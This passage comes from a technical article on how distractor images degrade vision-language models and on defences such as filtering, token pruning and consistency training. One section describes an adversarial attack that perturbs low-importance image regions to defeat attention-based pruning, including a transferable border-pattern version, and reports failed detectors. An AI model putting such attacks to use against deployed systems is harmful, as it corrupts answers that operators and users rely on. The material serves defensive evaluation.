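4. The language model receives only the images that the filter considers relevant, together with the question.

The compression reduces 100 photographs from 57,600 tokens to 3,200. But 10,000 photographs would still need 320,000 tokens, more than the language model accepts, so the filter has to discard most of the photographs. With both steps, the system can handle 10,000 photographs on one graphics card with 40 GB of memory.

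Wu and colleagues trained the filter and the language model together. Because missing the target is worse than letting a distractor through, they gave relevant images five times the weight of irrelevant ones in the filter's training. The language model saw only relevant images for the first 60% of training. They then added distractors so that the language model would learn to cope with the filter's mistakes.

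On the single-needle questions of Visual Haystacks, MIRAGE did better than every open model tested when given more than three photographs, and better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro when given more than 50. The second result is less impressive because those two models were not far above guessing with 100 photographs.

On RetVQA, an older test with one or two relevant images among up to 30, MIRAGE scored 67.6, compared with 34.6 for GPT-4o. But MIRAGE was trained on RetVQA's training questions and, as far as the researchers know, GPT-4o was not. MIRAGE's higher score may therefore reflect familiarity with the test as much as resistance to distractors.

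The main drawback of the compression is lost detail. To isolate this effect, Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with and without the compression on the same data. Cutting each image from 576 to 32 tokens lowered the model's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, from 58.2% to 47.1%. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, the score fell only from 85.9% to 83.9%. A system for receipts should therefore use compressed images only to find the right receipt, then send the original image to the model that reads the total.

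CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches text, can also filter the images. It was somewhat faster than MIRAGE's filter but missed relevant images more often. One possible reason is that, for a question such as "For the image containing a truck, is there a dog?", a general text match may favor pictures of dogs as much as pictures of trucks.

Neither filter has an obvious defence against distractor images that resemble the relevant one. Much of MIRAGE's training data came from single-image questions, to which the researchers added distractors on unrelated topics. A filter that has learned to tell receipts from street scenes may still accept the wrong receipt.

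### What a wrong choice costs

Huynh and colleagues tested the simplest form of filtering, in which the model picks one image and software removes the rest. With five distractors, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's circular accuracy (the share of questions it got right in every order of the options) from 51.4% to 66.9%, close to the 70.7% it reached with the target image alone.

Removal fully restored accuracy after a correct pick, so the benefit depends on how often the model picks correctly. Let *q* be the share of correct picks, *a* the accuracy with the target alone and *g* the accuracy of guessing. If a wrong pick leaves the model guessing, then

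accuracy after removal ≈ *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *g*

Removal is worthwhile only if this exceeds *b*, the accuracy with all images kept. That requires

*q* > (*b* − *g*) / (*a* − *g*)

The table applies the formula to What'sUp, which tests object positions with four answer options, so *g* is 25%. All figures are for five distractors, and the last two columns are calculated.

| Model | Accuracy with all images kept | Right image picked | Picks needed to break even | Predicted accuracy after removal |
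| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 74.1% | 85.4% | 68% | 87% |
| InternVL3 | 69.8% | 57.7% | 63% | 66% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 61.8% | 34.3% | 54% | 48% |

For Qwen2.5-VL, the prediction matches the measured 86.7%. The predictions for the other models agree with the results of Huynh and colleagues, who found that removal did not consistently help InternVL3 and was the worst of the four methods they tried on LLaVA-OneVision.

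An operator can estimate these quantities with a few hundred labelled examples before turning on such a filter. If the model often picks the wrong image, keeping two or three images instead of one is a reasonable compromise, because a single remaining distractor does much less harm than a missing target.

According to the formula, the filter becomes worse than no filter if an attacker lowers Qwen2.5-VL's share of correct picks on such questions from 85% to below 68%. Tests with random distractors don't measure how hard that would be.

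### Discarding visual tokens

Pruning applies the same idea to parts of images. The language model starts processing the full input, and after an early layer, software ranks the visual tokens and permanently drops the lowest-ranked ones. Pruning is mainly used to speed up the model, but removing irrelevant tokens could also reduce distraction.

A common way to score visual token *j* is to average the attention it receives from certain text tokens:

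*s<sub>j</sub>* = (1/|*R*|) × Σ<sub>*i* in *R*</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>*

*R* is the set of reference text tokens, often just the last one, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention from text token *i* to visual token *j*. If the software keeps 20% of the visual tokens, a receipt goes from 1,521 tokens to about 304.

Pruning is a doubtful defence because it ranks tokens by attention, which distractors already attract. A holiday picture that draws attention away from a receipt can push the receipt's tokens out of the top 20% that pruning keeps. Without pruning, later layers could still attend to those tokens.

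Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, show how an attacker can exploit the token ranking. They first added random noise to images and found that pruned models lost more accuracy than unpruned ones, especially when few tokens remained. Most of the accuracy came back when they made the software use the clean image's ranking. The noise had left the content largely readable but changed which tokens were kept.

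The attack changes pixels only in regions that the model ranks as unimportant, each by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. It raises those regions in the ranking and scrambles their content. In the main version, the attacker has a copy of the model and knows the pruning settings. The table shows accuracy with FastV, which prunes once, near the start of the language model.

| Model and test | Clean, all tokens | Clean, 20% kept | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, 20% kept |
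| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 95.5% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA, POPE | 97.8% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 91.4% | 66.6% | 85.9% | 19.2% |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 88.2% | 74.3% | 73.5% | 21.6% |

Pruning substantially lowers accuracy even without an attack, particularly for reading text, where Qwen2.5-VL lost about 25 points. The attack also harmed pruned models far more than unpruned ones. Keeping more tokens helped only partly. With half of them kept, the attack still lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE from 93.3% to 37.9%.

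The 6.1% warrants some caution because POPE asks yes-or-no questions, and a model that had merely lost the evidence would be right about half the time if the answers were balanced. A score this low suggests the model gave the same answer to nearly everything on an unbalanced set, or that many of its replies were unusable. The clean scores are also unusually high, given that LLaVA-1.5 scores 58.2% on TextVQA in Wu's table. The questions may be a subset the models found easy.

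A second version of the attack doesn't require a copy of the target model. The attacker adds a border that takes up about 30% of the enlarged image and fills it with a pattern computed on a different model. When the pattern was computed on LLaVA and pruning kept 20% of tokens, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE fell by 53% in relative terms, compared with 14% without pruning.

A border of irrelevant content around a target is close to a context overflow attack, but the attack also makes small changes to the original image.

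Zhang and colleagues then tried to stop the main version of the attack. One detector compared each image with rotated, blurred or compressed copies of itself, since some attacks make such copies look very different to a vision encoder. Clean and attacked images gave nearly the same results. Another looked for changes in the model's predictions and did no better than chance. The researchers also removed parts of each image before the model saw it, which had these effects on a pruned model:

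| Region removed | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.1% | 33.7% |
| Most important according to LLaVA | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Least important according to LLaVA | 83.6% | 34.2% |
| Least important according to Qwen2.5-VL | 80.6% | 39.8% |
| Random | 81.9% | 40.4% |

Removing the most important regions neutralized the attack but lowered accuracy on clean images by 18.6 points, because those regions usually contain the evidence. The other choices kept most of the clean accuracy but did little to stop the attack.

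Turning pruning off is more effective. In the same test, the unpruned model scored 95.4% on the attacked images. An operator who needs pruning for speed should at least run security tests at peak-load settings. Some systems prune more heavily under load, so a test at a quiet time could miss the problem.

These results don't apply to every kind of compression. MIRAGE, for example, doesn't use an attention ranking to produce its 32 tokens. *More Images, More Problems?* improved counting by averaging neighboring tokens, which doesn't rank them either, but it cautions that tasks with very small details might need a method that adapts the resolution.

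### Training a model to ignore distractors

The remaining defences leave the distractors in the input and change how the model handles them. Huynh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answer with and without distractors. The training minimizes

*L* = *L*<sub>CE</sub> + (λ/4) × Σ<sub>*N* in {1, 2, 4, 8}</sub> KL(sg[*p*<sub>0</sub>] ‖ *p<sub>N</sub>*)

*L*<sub>CE</sub> is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary training, which is large when the model gives the correct option a low probability. *p*<sub>0</sub> is the model's probability distribution over the answer options when it sees only the target, and *p<sub>N</sub>* is the distribution when *N* distractors are present. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second is from the first:

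KL(*p*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *p<sub>N</sub>*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>0</sub>(*k*) × ln(*p*<sub>0</sub>(*k*)/*p<sub>N</sub>*(*k*))

Suppose a question about the receipt has two options. The model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% when it sees the receipt alone, and 60% and 40% when it also sees holiday pictures. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be zero if the pictures had not changed the probabilities, and about 0.55 if they had reversed the preference to 40% and 60%.

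The sum divided by 4 is an average over four different distractor counts. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts relative to correctness. The marker sg, for "stop-gradient", means that *p*<sub>0</sub> is treated as fixed during training. Without it, the model could also reduce the loss by becoming less certain about the receipt when the receipt appears alone.

The consistency term doesn't measure whether *p*<sub>0</sub> is correct. If the model misreads the receipt when it is shown alone, this term trains the model to misread it among other pictures too. Only the cross-entropy term trains the model toward the correct answer.

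The researchers trained the model on 12,708 questions about everyday scenes, science diagrams, medical images and geometry, none of them from the five test sets. The distractors came from the same source as the target. They left the vision encoder unchanged and adjusted the language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For comparison, they trained a copy of the model on the same data without the consistency term.

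The table compares the defences' circular accuracy on the five test sets. The fourth column is the average over one, two, three and five distractors.

| Defence for Qwen2.5-VL | Target alone | Five distractors | Average with distractors | Drop from none to five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.7% | 51.4% | 59.3% | 19.3 points |
| Delimiter scaling | 70.7% | 55.7% | 61.0% | 15.0 points |
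| Training with an attention mask | 72.8% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 9.8 points |
| Ordinary training | 72.0% | 64.1% | 66.6% | 7.9 points |
| Consistency training (λ = 1) | 74.8% | 67.0% | 69.6% | 7.8 points |
| Keeping only the image the model picks | 70.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 3.8 points |

Consistency training raised accuracy with five distractors by 15.6 points. Ordinary training on the same data raised it by 12.7 points, so about four fifths of the gain came from training on examples with distractors. The consistency term added the other 2.9 points.

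Adding five distractors lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount with either kind of training, 7.9 and 7.8 points (last column). The consistency term made the model about 3 points more accurate both with the target alone and with five distractors, but it did not make the model noticeably less sensitive to distractors.

Consistency training helped partly by limiting side effects. On MIMIC's counting questions with the target alone, ordinary training lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 61.2%, while consistency training kept it at 67.9%. On What'sUp without distractors, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 85.9% with ordinary training and to 88.4% with consistency training. On CV-Bench, ordinary training did slightly better than consistency training at every number of distractors.

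Huynh and colleagues tried four values of λ. Average accuracy with distractors ranged from 67.1% to 69.6%, and λ = 1 gave the highest. If they chose that value based on its results on the test questions, the advantage over ordinary training may be slightly smaller on new data.

Both kinds of training made the question tokens attend less to the distractors and more to the target, even though neither loss includes an attention term. The shift was concentrated in the middle layers, where most of the interference had appeared in the knockout experiments.

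Filtering out every image except the one the model picks did almost as well as consistency training with five distractors, and it requires no training. Filtering was better on three of the five test sets and worse on CLEVR and BLINK. The two methods could also be combined, with the trained model answering when the filter keeps more than one image.

### Attention masks and delimiter scaling

The attention mask comes from *More Images, More Problems?*. In the deeper layers, it lets each visual token attend only to tokens from its own image, while text tokens can still attend to everything. This keeps the contents of different images apart and saves computation.

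In the original tests, the average score of LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters on the four MIMIC tasks rose from 54.0 to 63.8 after training with the mask. Its counting score rose from 29.7% to 51.2%. The researchers didn't train a 7-billion-parameter version without the mask because of the compute required, so these figures don't separate the mask's effect from that of the new training data.

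The smaller version, with half a billion parameters, was trained both with and without the mask. The masked model averaged 49.4 on the MIMIC tasks, compared with 45.5 for the unmasked one, but it scored lower on six other tests, at 41.2 compared with 42.7. The comparison is also uneven, because the masked model was trained with LoRA and the unmasked one had all its weights trained. The masked model's clearer advantage is that it needs an estimated 81% less computation.

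Huynh and colleagues found that applying the mask to Qwen2.5-VL made little difference beyond ordinary training. It raised average accuracy with distractors by 0.4 points and lowered accuracy with five distractors by 1.1 points. This fits their knockout results, in which most of the interference passed from the distractors into the text, which the mask does not block. But their questions need only one image, and the mask may be more useful for tasks that combine several images, such as the counting tasks its inventors designed it for.

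Delimiter scaling needs no training. At a few chosen layers, it enlarges the vectors of the tokens that mark the boundaries between images, so that each image's tokens attend more strongly to their own marker. In one check, *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* found that the third image's tokens increased their attention to their own marker about 52 times as much as to the first image's marker, and 9 times as much as to the second's.

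The gain was small and uneven in Huynh's comparison. Averaged over the numbers of distractors, accuracy rose by 9.3 points on CLEVR but fell by 3.8 on MIMIC. Huynh and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 8 in the first four layers throughout, whereas the original researchers used 10% of the test questions to choose the layers and the factor. An operator who chose them that way would need labelled examples of the task and access to the model's internal vectors.

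### What an operator can do without the weights

Most companies use a commercial model through an API and can't retrain it, mask its attention or see how the provider compresses images. They can still control what goes into each request. For expense claims, a sensible procedure would be to accept one receipt per upload, crop the image to the receipt at full resolution and ask for the total in a request that contains only the cropped image and that question. The software should also check that the receipt's print, after any shrinking, is at least as large as the smallest print the model has read reliably in tests.

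If several images have to arrive together, the software can check each one in a separate call before asking the main question. If more than one passes, it should keep them all or ask a person to choose, rather than silently discard some. Telling the model to ignore the other images is a poor substitute. Even after consistency training, Qwen2.5-VL's circular accuracy with five distractors was 62.3% when the prompt named the target and 67.0% with the ordinary prompt.

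For high-value decisions, the operator could ask the question twice, once with all the images and once with only the selected one, and have a person review the claim if the answers differ. This check borrows the idea behind consistency training, but it roughly doubles the number of requests and misses cases where the filter picks a decoy that produces the same wrong answer both times. With a model as easily distracted as Qwen2.5-VL, it would also flag many honest claims.

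These recommendations are based on tests with distractors that were not chosen to defeat the defence. Pruning failed badly when tested against an attack designed to defeat it. Published results for the selection step, MIRAGE's filter and consistency training cover only ordinary distractors, but in the experiments with icons on screenshots, distractors chosen by querying the model did far more harm than random ones.

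A proper test would let the attacker query the defended system and choose distractors that get past it, such as pictures that the filter accepts as relevant. It would compare their effect with that of an equal number of random distractors on the same questions, with and without the defence. Huynh's models would be a good place to start, because the trained versions share the same training data and differ only in method. If the attacker's distractors reduced their accuracy as much as the untrained model's, the training would have taught them to ignore only the kind of distractors used in training.
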